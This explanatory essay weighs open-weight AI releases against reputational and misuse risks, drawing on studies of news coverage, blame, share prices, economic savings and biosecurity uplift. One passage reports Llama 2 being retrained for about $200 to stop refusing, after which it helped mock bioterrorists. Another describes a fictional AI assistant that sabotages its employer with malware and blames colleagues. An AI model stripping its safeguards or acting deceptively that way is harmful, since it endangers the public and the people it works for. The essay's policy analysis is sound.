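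Several of the headlines mention China but not Z.ai. That may suit Z.ai, whose name most Western readers don't know, but it spreads the suspicion to Moonshot, Alibaba and every other Chinese developer. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 letter to Meta showed the same kind of spillover, though here the suspicion spreads by country.

### Open releases that followed

Large releases continued in the autumn, which suggests that such coverage did not frighten companies away from open weights. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, about two weeks after Anthropic's warning. The Next Web reported in late October, around the time of the worst disclosures, that the French company Mistral had published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. On 1 December Amazon, which had signed the July letter, published Ergo and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The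 Rundown AI, an AI newsletter.

Amazon's case is the most telling because it has a famous name, a huge retail business and as much to lose from a scandal as Google had in 2022. It seems to have seen anxiety about Chinese models as a sales opportunity and a reason to release its own model. Some American customers wanted cheap weights they could run themselves but felt uneasy about getting them from China, and newspaper coverage of the danger of GLM-5.3 made an American substitute more attractive.

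These releases can't show that nobody was deterred, since a company can shelve an open model without announcing it. Ergo, like Muse Spark Open, was not at the frontier. It passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, so Amazon was not risking the first disaster caused by the world's best model.

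## What studies show about news coverage and blame

Researchers have used newspaper archives, experiments and share prices to test parts of the argument's premises about coverage, blame and loss. Their work is useful because a few companies' releases in the autumn of 2026 can't show how the press and the public usually behave. But very little of it concerns a stranger doing harm with a downloaded model, so most of it applies only by analogy.

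### What newspapers write about openness

Paris, Guo and Moon (2025), in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, analysed 223 articles that six newspapers published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched for phrases such as "open source AI" and "open weights", and kept every article with at least one sentence entirely about openness in AI. They noted which benefits and risks each article named.

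Benefits came up about twice as often as risks. Of the 223 articles, 147 (66%) named at least one benefit to society, such as faster innovation or cheaper products, and 71 (32%) named at least one risk. There were also 59 mentions of benefits to the company itself, such as market share, some of them in the same articles. Only 44 articles (20%) mentioned misuse, which included disinformation, fraud, hacking, weapons and fake sexual images. Twenty-three mentioned the developer's loss of control, and 15 called openness risky without naming a particular danger.

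Misuse also rarely prompted articles about openness. Security and safety were the main subject of 25 articles, but openness was a minor topic in most of them. Of the 30 articles that dealt only with openness, none was mainly about security, while 18 were mainly about a company or a new model, six about market competition and six about governance.

The papers differed a great deal.

| Newspaper | Articles | Share that appeared after DeepSeek released R1 | Treatment of openness |
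|---|---|---|---|
| *Le Monde* | 65 | 20% | Risks and benefits, often in separate articles |
| *China Daily* | 54 | 65% | Consistently favourable |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 45 | 40% | Risks and benefits |
| *New York Times* | 32 | 19% | Risks and benefits, more often in the same article |
| *Washington Post* | 22 | 14% | Risks and benefits, often in separate articles; 27% of articles mainly about safety |
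| *USA Today* | 5 | 80% | Mostly benefits |

*China Daily*, which Paris and colleagues point out isn't an independent news outlet, supplied almost a quarter of the articles. Leaving it out would not reverse the result. Even if all 54 of its articles named a benefit and none named a risk, 55% of the remaining 169 would name a benefit, 42% would name a risk, and 26% would mention misuse.

*Le Monde* and the *Washington Post* cover risks and benefits in separate articles, which may matter more than the totals. Someone who reads an article about faked child abuse images may never see the one about cheaper software. Paris and colleagues cite earlier research which found that one-sided articles polarise opinion more than balanced ones.

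DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In the next ten weeks, the six newspapers published 79 of the articles, compared with 59 in all of 2024. Thirty-five of the 79 were entirely about DeepSeek.

This is good evidence that misuse did not dominate ordinary coverage of openness. These papers covered open models more often as a business story than as a crime story. But the study by Paris and colleagues can't show what would follow a grave incident, because no attack or death in those years was widely attributed to an open model. Their search could also miss articles about misuse, because a report that a criminal used Llama might name the model without discussing openness.

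News coverage in the weeks after R1's release shows how quickly one event, even a product release, can dominate the subject. If a disaster had brought another 79 articles, all of them about misuse, the share of articles mentioning misuse would have risen from 20% to 41%.

Coverage of AI's dangers in general has grown, though perhaps no faster than coverage of AI. Yanhui Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that articles about AI risk rose from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

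### Why one bad event can outweigh many quiet ones

Reporters don't cover ordinary uses of a language model, such as summarising a chapter for a student, so a million such uses may produce no articles while one attempted poisoning produces hundreds. This can happen even if reporters aren't biased against AI.

Readers also prefer bad news, though only slightly. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), by Claire Robertson and colleagues, used records from the website Upworthy, which had tested different headlines for the same story on its visitors. The records covered about 105,000 headlines, with 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Since people clicked about 15 times per thousand views, that is roughly one more click for every 2,800 views. An editor with millions of readers would notice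 the difference, but it is far too small to explain by itself why a single event would define a company.

Trust seems to be easier to lose than to gain. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported asking people how 45 imaginary news items would change their trust in the managers of a local nuclear power plant. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. It is also hard to make news out of a plant's safe years or a model's harmless uses.

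*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and colleagues, combines such effects into one account. News of an event passes through reporters, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom may make the event seem more or less serious. People then act on the version that reaches them. They stop buying, sue, or demand new laws, and the damage can spread to other companies in the same business. The standard example is the accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody but contributed to stricter rules and higher costs for the American nuclear industry. Publicity can therefore be far out of proportion to the direct harm, as the argument about misuse stories requires.

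The same chain can also make an event seem smaller. When PromptLock turned out to be a university project, the security press corrected the story within days and it faded. Kasperson and colleagues describe how amplification works but don't predict which events will trigger it.

Events may matter most when people take them as a sign of worse to come, as they often do with an unfamiliar technology. If so, the first serious misuse of an open model might damage reputations more than the tenth, as the fear of a single story assumes.

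### Who people blame for misuse

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the argument's third premise. British and American participants read about a fictional bank robbery carried out by a widely used AI system. In one version, a malicious user told the system to break into accounts at a particular bank. The developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways of attacking banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the user asked only for quick money and then left the system alone, and the developer had failed to test it properly. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

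| Party | User ordered the robbery; developer ignored its tests (81 people) | User asked only for money; developer tested too little (78 people) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |
| AI system | 49 | 68 |

Participants blamed the malicious user most, and the ten-point gap between user and developer was statistically significant. But they still gave the developer 78 out of 100, which is a lot of blame for a company whose product a criminal abused. Blaming the developer apparently didn't reduce blame for the user, who got about 87 in an earlier experiment that described the same robbery without mentioning the developer.

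Participants also thought the robbery would have been much less likely without the developer's part in it (29 out of 100) than without the user's (59). This is awkward for a company that plans to argue in its defense that the culprit could have found the same help elsewhere. However, participants read nothing about rival models or search engines, so they had little reason to consider marginal risk.

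The story also gave participants good reasons to be angry with the developer, which in one version knew of the danger and in the other hadn't looked for it. Carro and Lagnado did not include a version in which the developer had tested carefully and found little, as OpenAI said it had with gpt-oss. A careful developer would probably get less blame, but this experiment can't show how much less.

The experiments also did not vary whether the model was open. In an earlier set of experiments, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people's blame of a developer depended partly on how much control they thought the developer had over the system's decisions. This suggests that people would blame the publisher of an open model less, unless they blame it for choosing to give up control, but none of these experiments tested that.

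Blame works differently in court, because a jury has to divide a fixed amount of it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that offered the system, and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed the checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of them.

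The participants then learned that an AI can't be legally at fault, and divided the blame again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three people had originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another spread it among the other three roughly in proportion to their existing shares, which left the company with 47%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

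In 71 (73%) of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, not all of that fault moved to the company. Many of those people had simply raised everyone's share proportionally. By a stricter measure that allows for this, some fault still moved disproportionately to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgements (27%). Blame placed on an AI therefore doesn't automatically pass to the company behind it.

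That is mildly reassuring for developers, but these cases involved unintended harm from a system the company ran itself. Nguyen and colleagues also describe earlier findings that were less favorable to developers. People expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines caused, and jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. A user may therefore get more of the blame while the company pays more.

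### Whether people judge all AIs by one

The fear that a single misuse could end openness depends on spillover, where people think worse of other AIs after one behaves badly. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested for this in *The AI Double Standard*. In two online experiments, Americans read about an office assistant, either human or AI. In half the stories, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on its employer's equipment as an excuse for falling behind, and got its colleagues into trouble. In the other half, it installed ordinary software and work went on as usual.

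Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things.

| Experiment | Group that participants rated | After neutral act | After immoral act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (720 people) | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| 1 | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| 2 (684 people) | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
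| 2 | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's bad act damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether the assistants were human or AI. The act accounted for 13% of the variation in ratings of the group that other factors left unexplained, a fairly large effect by the usual rule of thumb. The difference in damage between chatbots and people was not statistically significant.

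In the second experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked participants about AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct made people think worse of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but made no significant difference to their view of humans when Ezal was human. This contrast, the double standard in the paper's title, accounted for about 4% of the variation. The immoral act also lowered ratings of how likely AIs were to behave well and how much moral concern they deserved, but these effects were even smaller.

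Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another but know from experience how much humans vary. This is plausible, though the researchers did not test it. Participants also started with a much better opinion of AIs than of humans. Even after reading about a treacherous AI, they thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15).

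In these experiments the AI itself chose to do harm, whereas in a misuse story a person makes that choice and the model complies. Readers of a misuse story might therefore draw conclusions about criminals rather than about other models. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, so the results don't show whether the bad impression would last a month. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 related experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants in total, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. People again generalised more readily from an AI's failure than from a human's, but those failures didn't involve misuse either.

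Participants in the second experiment thought worse of AIs in general, a group that includes closed models. If misuse spills over in the same way, a scandal about Llama could also damage trust in ChatGPT, and staying closed would protect a company less than the argument supposes. Participants in these experiments did not rate open and closed models separately, so the idea that people would turn against open models in particular rests on statements by politicians and commentators.

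### What incidents cost a company

Researchers can use a listed company's share price to estimate the cost of bad news. They compare how the price moved around an event with how they would expect it to move given the rest of the market, and call the difference an abnormal return.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures of AI services and found that they reduced the companies' value. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness, which fits the reaction to Bard's mistake about a telescope. Small companies lost a larger share of their value than large ones. This complicates the claim that a famous company has the most to fear, though a 1% loss for Google would still be far more money than a 20% loss for most start-ups.

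Song and colleagues also found that recent failures hurt more than older ones. If investors were getting used to AI going wrong, recent failures should have hurt less. This is some evidence against the hope that the first scandal does nearly all the damage, although AI also became more important to many companies over the same years, which could explain the pattern.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss, 21.04%. It covers only five American firms, so one or two collapses would be enough to produce an average that high. The loss that spread to the rest of the financial industry was 0.13% over three days, about 160 times smaller. In this small sample, shareholders blamed the firm that had the incident and mostly left its competitors alone.

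Studies of this kind can also find effects that aren't there. Share prices tend to swing more than usual around bad news, and several companies' prices may move together for reasons unrelated to the news, both of which make chance movements look meaningful. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrects for these problems in data on cyber incidents from 2012 to 2022 and, contrary to earlier research, finds no statistically significant effect across the market. Cyber incidents are a reasonable comparison for AI misuse because in both, a criminal usually does the harm and the press names the company.

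Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by kind of AI risk and tested whether shares that were sensitive to each kind of news earned higher average returns. Investors normally demand a higher return for a risk they can't avoid by owning many different shares. Shen found no reliable premium for exposure to news about misuse. Only misinformation news carried a consistent premium, and the peaks in that coverage were mainly about AI laws and policy. Misuse could still be costly for the company involved, because it can't spread the risk of its own scandal across a portfolio as an investor can.

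Companies' filings also suggest that most AI incidents do not seriously threaten a company's value. American listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the companies involved made before and after them. Half the incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed as a risk, and only about 1% led the company to revise its warnings to reflect the particular incident.

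The incidents may still have harmed the companies, despite the silence. Lawyers may prefer vague wording, and a company that has already warned of a risk needn't rewrite the warning each time. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk. A developer worried about a misuse story might therefore do better to publish its weights with a frank warning than to keep quiet about the danger.

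### Which premises the evidence supports

The best-supported premise behind the fear of a single misuse story is that people will blame the developer. They readily blame a company for a crime someone else committed with its AI, at least when the company ignored a known danger. Good evidence also shows that one AI's misconduct affects people's opinion of other AIs, but it comes from stories in which the AI itself was at fault.

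The premise about coverage is weak for ordinary times, since four out of five articles on openness did not mention misuse. It becomes much more plausible after a disaster, because bad news gets attention and one event can quickly dominate coverage of the subject. The premise about loss is weaker than executives might expect. AI failures can lower share prices, but estimates of the effect vary widely, and none of these studies isolates the misuse of open models or compares the loss with what a company gains by publishing them. Share prices also capture little of the loss of staff or political goodwill, and they do not directly measure any loss to a non-profit group such as EleutherAI.

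Nobody appears to have measured whether people blame a developer more for misuse of an open model than of a closed one, although the decision to withhold weights depends on that difference. It would not be hard to test this with four versions of Carro and Lagnado's robbery scenario, varying whether the model is open or closed and whether the developer is careful or careless. With about 80 people reading each version, as in their study, about 320 participants would give a first estimate.

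## Weighing the feared story against the benefits of openness

A developer deciding whether to publish weights must weigh a possible scandal against benefits that go mostly to other people. Some of those benefits are well documented, and economists have estimated the monetary value of one. The harms are harder to estimate because the worst of them has never happened.

### What people gain from open weights

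Researchers need the weights to study how a model arrives at an answer, or how easily retraining removes its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues list studies that open models made possible, including one that developed attacks on open models and found that they also worked on closed ones. Open weights let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. To trace how a bias got into a model, though, researchers also need the training data, which most developers don't release.

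Open models are cheap because any company can host them and hosts compete on price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

An organisation can also run an open model on its own computers, so confidential records never leave the building. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. Of the three models with the best results for their price, two had open weights, and these cost $2.07 and $3.73 to test. GPT-5.5 cost $38.60, and at least one cheaper model did as well or better. A hospital that rents an open model from an outside host loses much of the privacy advantage, though it can choose the host.

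The best-known example of an open model helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) offers broader evidence, reporting results for 26 models on a test of detecting cyber threats. When the models could take up to 300 steps, GLM-5.3 Flash scored highest, at a cost of $2. Under the test's usual limit of 70 steps, Kimi K3 scored 0.01 points above the best closed model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Open models therefore seem about as good as closed ones at this work. Attackers can download them too, so the result doesn't show that openness helps defenders more than attackers.

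Open weights also spread power. The developer of a closed model decides how it behaves for every user, while people who download an open model can change its behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues add that thousands of products that depend on one model may all fail together. But they doubt that open models will reduce the power of the few companies that make the chips. Power may also move from one group of companies to another. Chinese models were six of the nine most used in late November 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

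### A $25 billion estimate

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and better than the closed ones they used.

Nagle and Yue began with usage and prices on OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens there, despite costing roughly six times as much. They then added performance scores from two services that rate models, and looked for cases where a customer had paid for a closed model although a cheaper open model scored higher. Switching in all those cases would have saved between $104 million and $146 million over the year, or 57% to 80% of what customers spent on OpenRouter.

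They extended this to the whole market using three estimates of its size: $35.1 billion, $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. The total saving ranges from about $20 billion, using the smallest saving and the smallest market, to about $48 billion, using the largest of each. Their preferred estimate of the saving is roughly 70% of the smallest market.

Customers did not actually save this $24.8 billion. Nagle and Yue also estimated the value of the open models people were already using, by calculating the effect of moving those users to closed models, and got only $350 million to $1.23 billion. The $24.8 billion also leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle concedes in an article by Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that companies build whole systems around a closed model and can't replace it easily. Some customers may also have had good reasons, such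 as reliability, for paying more. And part of what customers would save is profit that closed developers would lose, so society would gain less than $24.8 billion.

The estimate is too low in other respects, because it ignores research, fine-tuned models, and models that people run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue are frank about these gaps, though Nagle isn't a neutral party, since he is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

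Customers have since moved towards open models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, although closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. At Vercel, which runs a similar service, the open share rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Both services attract developers who like to compare models, so their figures probably overstate the change elsewhere. Some of the new use also exists only because it is cheap, so its value can't be estimated from closed models' prices.

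### Savings without a story

If a billion people shared $24.8 billion a year equally, each would get about $25. Most wouldn't notice, because the saving would reach them as a slightly cheaper app, and few know which model an app runs on. Even the benefits of AI as a whole are small for many people. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports how much money Americans would want to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 but the median was $11.40, so a minority gets most of the value.

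Security benefits are even harder to report. If a hospital repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no attack, no victim and usually no article. Paris and colleagues found that newspapers mention the benefits of openness more often than the risks, but a general remark about cheaper software is unlikely to offset a story about a specific person who was hurt.

Companies that gain a great deal from open release can speak up for it themselves, but a student who gained $25 has no reason to. The signatories of the July 2026 letter, which Microsoft (2026) hosts, argue for example that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider.

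### Measuring what an open model adds

A developer can judge harm by marginal risk, which is how much its model adds to the danger, instead of by news coverage. Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk in six steps. They applied this framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the incomplete studies. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 17 people pretended to be terrorists who wanted the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Gopal and colleagues chose that virus partly because most people today have some immunity to its descendants. Participants spent one to three hours questioning the official version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version that other people had retrained to stop refusing.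 The official version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained everything needed, though one person came close.

| Step | What the analyst should establish | Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on the Llama 2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources | Clear: someone without training obtains a pandemic virus |
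| Existing risk | How likely this is without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the way | Partial: covers immunity and scarce skills, but not controls on materials |
| Marginal risk | What the open model adds to web search or closed models | Missing |
| Ease of defence | How well society could respond to the added danger | Missing: proposes liability and insurance, with no evidence that they would work |
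| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion rests on | Missing |

The most damaging gap is in the fourth step. The study had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show whether the altered model got people further than a search engine would have. Its comparison of the two versions of Llama 2 is convincing only about the effect of removing safeguards. Removing them cost about $200, compared with the millions Meta spent training the model.

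Gopal and colleagues anticipated the complaint and replied that they had never claimed the information was otherwise unobtainable. They argued that a model collects and explains scattered material, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. This is plausible, but their study had no control group to test it. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that compared language models with the internet, and neither found that the models significantly improved access to the information an attacker would need.

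The six steps don't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples in February 2024. For finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. GLM-5.3 has since made that judgement harder to defend. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the risk considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a particular person on an ordinary computer, and the victims have few effective defences.

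The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare added harm with added benefit or account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Analysts also often skip the comparison it requires. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations of open models still did not systematically compare them with existing alternatives.

### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

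The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the most serious argument for restraint in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay he wrote after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. In most years nobody would die, because the estimate comes almost entirely from a small chance of an enormous pandemic.

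Greenblatt uses Covid, which he estimates killed about 30 million people, as the benchmark for such a pandemic, and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or some pandemics worse than Covid. He calls the figure very uncertain.

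It depends on there being enough people who want to cause a pandemic and are at least slightly competent, and on closed models having safeguards good enough to stop those people from using them instead. He also assumes that biological defences stay roughly as they are. He thinks most of the risk at this level of ability could disappear if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders and customers much better.

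Greenblatt's estimate includes harm caused by publicity. He worries that a few early incidents with heavy media coverage could give other people the idea, as he thinks happens with mass shootings in the United States. A misuse story could then lead to more misuse as well as damage a company's reputation.

He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even the low end is about four times Nagle and Yue's estimate of unclaimed savings. The comparison overstates the benefit of the dangerous models, because customers could get many of those savings from weaker ones.

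Yet Greenblatt does not think people who worry about AI should campaign against releasing such models. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at about 30%, and believes open weights reduce that danger by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths, though he calls that judgment uncertain. He won't campaign for release either, because that would mean "paying a large tax in blood". He expects his answer to change once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

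Readers challenged Greenblatt's estimates of both the benefits and the risks. One saw little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's full-sized models, since most worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the dangerous ones closed. Greenblatt replied that researchers would probably use larger models over time, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain. Another reader pointed out that terrorists already ignore plenty of cheap ways to kill large numbers of people. Greenblatt accepted that there are few potential bioterrorists, but answered that a few competent attempts would be enough to account for a probability this low.

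### What a trial of 2025 models can show

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) supplies the comparison missing from the Llama 2 study. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that represent the steps of building a virus, working with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, which made them more like open models.

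Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

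So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give ordinary students the skills of a virologist, and that high scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work. It hardly contradicts Greenblatt's estimate, which applies only to models that significantly help amateurs. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, used as well as possible, had reached that level. The participants had o3, but only four hours of training in using such models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The average student's performance is also weak evidence of what the rare, determined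 person his estimate depends on could do.

The trial shows much less about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill with them will improve. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. The gains already look larger on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Machines may also take over some of the manual work that the students failed at. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) report in *ABC-Bench* that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert at three computer-based biology tasks, one of which was programming a laboratory robot.

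By late 2026, anyone could download models far stronger than those in the trial. Repeating the trial with one of these models would be slow and expensive, but it would show much more about the danger of open weights than another written test.

### Whether headlines point to the right harms

Fear of headlines is a poor guide to which misuses do the most harm if coverage depends on how vivid a misuse is and whether a reporter can name the model. PromptLock made the news even though it had no victims, while fake sexual images have hurt a great many people who are never named in the news. A company that reacts to coverage will therefore sometimes focus on preventing a less harmful misuse.

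In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks goes further and objects to restricting open models on weak evidence of any kind. He argues that regulators should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. He thinks banks, social networks, security companies and the sellers of dangerous materials should also help prevent harm. If open models always stay behind closed ones, he warns, everyone will have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which he calls "digital feudalism".

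Brooks would accept some rules, such as requiring companies to have models independently tested before release, share the results with government institutes, and explain each decision in writing. A company that did all this would also have a better answer to a hostile reporter than one that had only worried about its image.

Brooks's demand for confident evidence works well for harms that start small, because regulators can watch them grow, but badly for pandemics, where the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. Özcan and colleagues make this objection when they warn against mistaking the absence of a catastrophe for proof of safety. Brooks also wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Since GLM-5.3, that claim is much harder to defend for hacking.

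Others might defend the fear of bad press as crude but useful, because developers otherwise bear little of the harm they help cause. Gopal and colleagues examined a draft of the EU's AI law and concluded that if a terrorist used a retrained open model, the third party who had retrained it would be liable and the original developer probably would not. Concern for its reputation may be the only restraint on a developer that has no legal obligations.

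That restraint is weakest for the largest and least traceable harms. Gopal and colleagues propose a more exact rule, under which developers that publish a model's weights, or let someone steal them, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size, whoever used the model to cause it. Developers would also have to buy insurance. Premiums would rise with a model's biological abilities, and a harmless model would cost nothing extra to insure.

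On Greenblatt's figures, an insurer would need to charge at least $100 billion a year to cover a model that helps amateurs make weapons. No developer would pay that to give a model away, so the rule would amount to a ban on such models. Gopal and colleagues would allow a cap on liability, like the one for American nuclear plants, but the public would bear any losses above the cap.

### Restraint now, openness later

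Gopal and colleagues also argue that withholding dangerous models protects the technology. They too cite the damage that accidents did to the nuclear industry, and they expect a pandemic caused with AI to be worse. On this view, a developer that holds back a dangerous model helps keep thousands of harmless models legal.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, turn this into a plan for tiered release, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model passed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download it under rules like those for the UK Biobank's medical records. Other researchers could use it in a "sandbox", a closed environment for running experiments without access to the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for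 any tier. Government safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds with outside specialists, so that companies wouldn't set their own.

The approved download is the weakest part of the plan. Meta tried one with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week. As an invented example, if 1,000 researchers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Sandboxes are safer, but somebody has to pay for them, and researchers can do only what the operator allows. The plan also binds only developers that join it.

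Greenblatt doubts that early restraint is worth the political effort. Campaigners would have to fight popular opponents over models whose release might do more good than harm, and a win would only set a precedent of questionable value. He expects large companies and governments to lose interest in publishing the most dangerous models anyway, though he admits they might not recognise the danger in time. Brooks worries that temporary restraint would become permanent, because the thresholds in proposed laws would discourage any open model near the frontier.

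### Safety as a cover for business

A closed developer has a commercial reason to warn that open weights are unsafe, whether or not the warning is true, because free models limit what it can charge even if few of its customers switch. The analyst Nick Patience writes in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

Open developers also have commercial motives. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a developer. Developers who release their models anyway must expect a later benefit, which may be commercial. Özcan and colleagues note that a company may give away models to increase demand for its other products.

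An argument can be correct even if the people making it profit from it. Gopal and colleagues had no chatbot to sell. They describe themselves as makers of open-source software and wrote that they "profoundly regret" their findings. Motives matter more when a company asks the public to trust evidence that it won't publish.

Outsiders can sometimes infer why a company keeps a model closed by watching what it does after others openly release equally capable ones. Publishing another such model adds little danger, so a company that cared only about marginal risk would have less reason to keep its own closed. Commercial reasons can last longer. OpenAI does not appear to have published the weights of GPT-3, although open models surpassed it years ago and it could hardly endanger anyone now. Neither safety nor fear of a misuse story explains this well. OpenAI may have commercial reasons, it may be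 cautious about legal risk from the training data, or it may not think releasing an obsolete model is worth the trouble.
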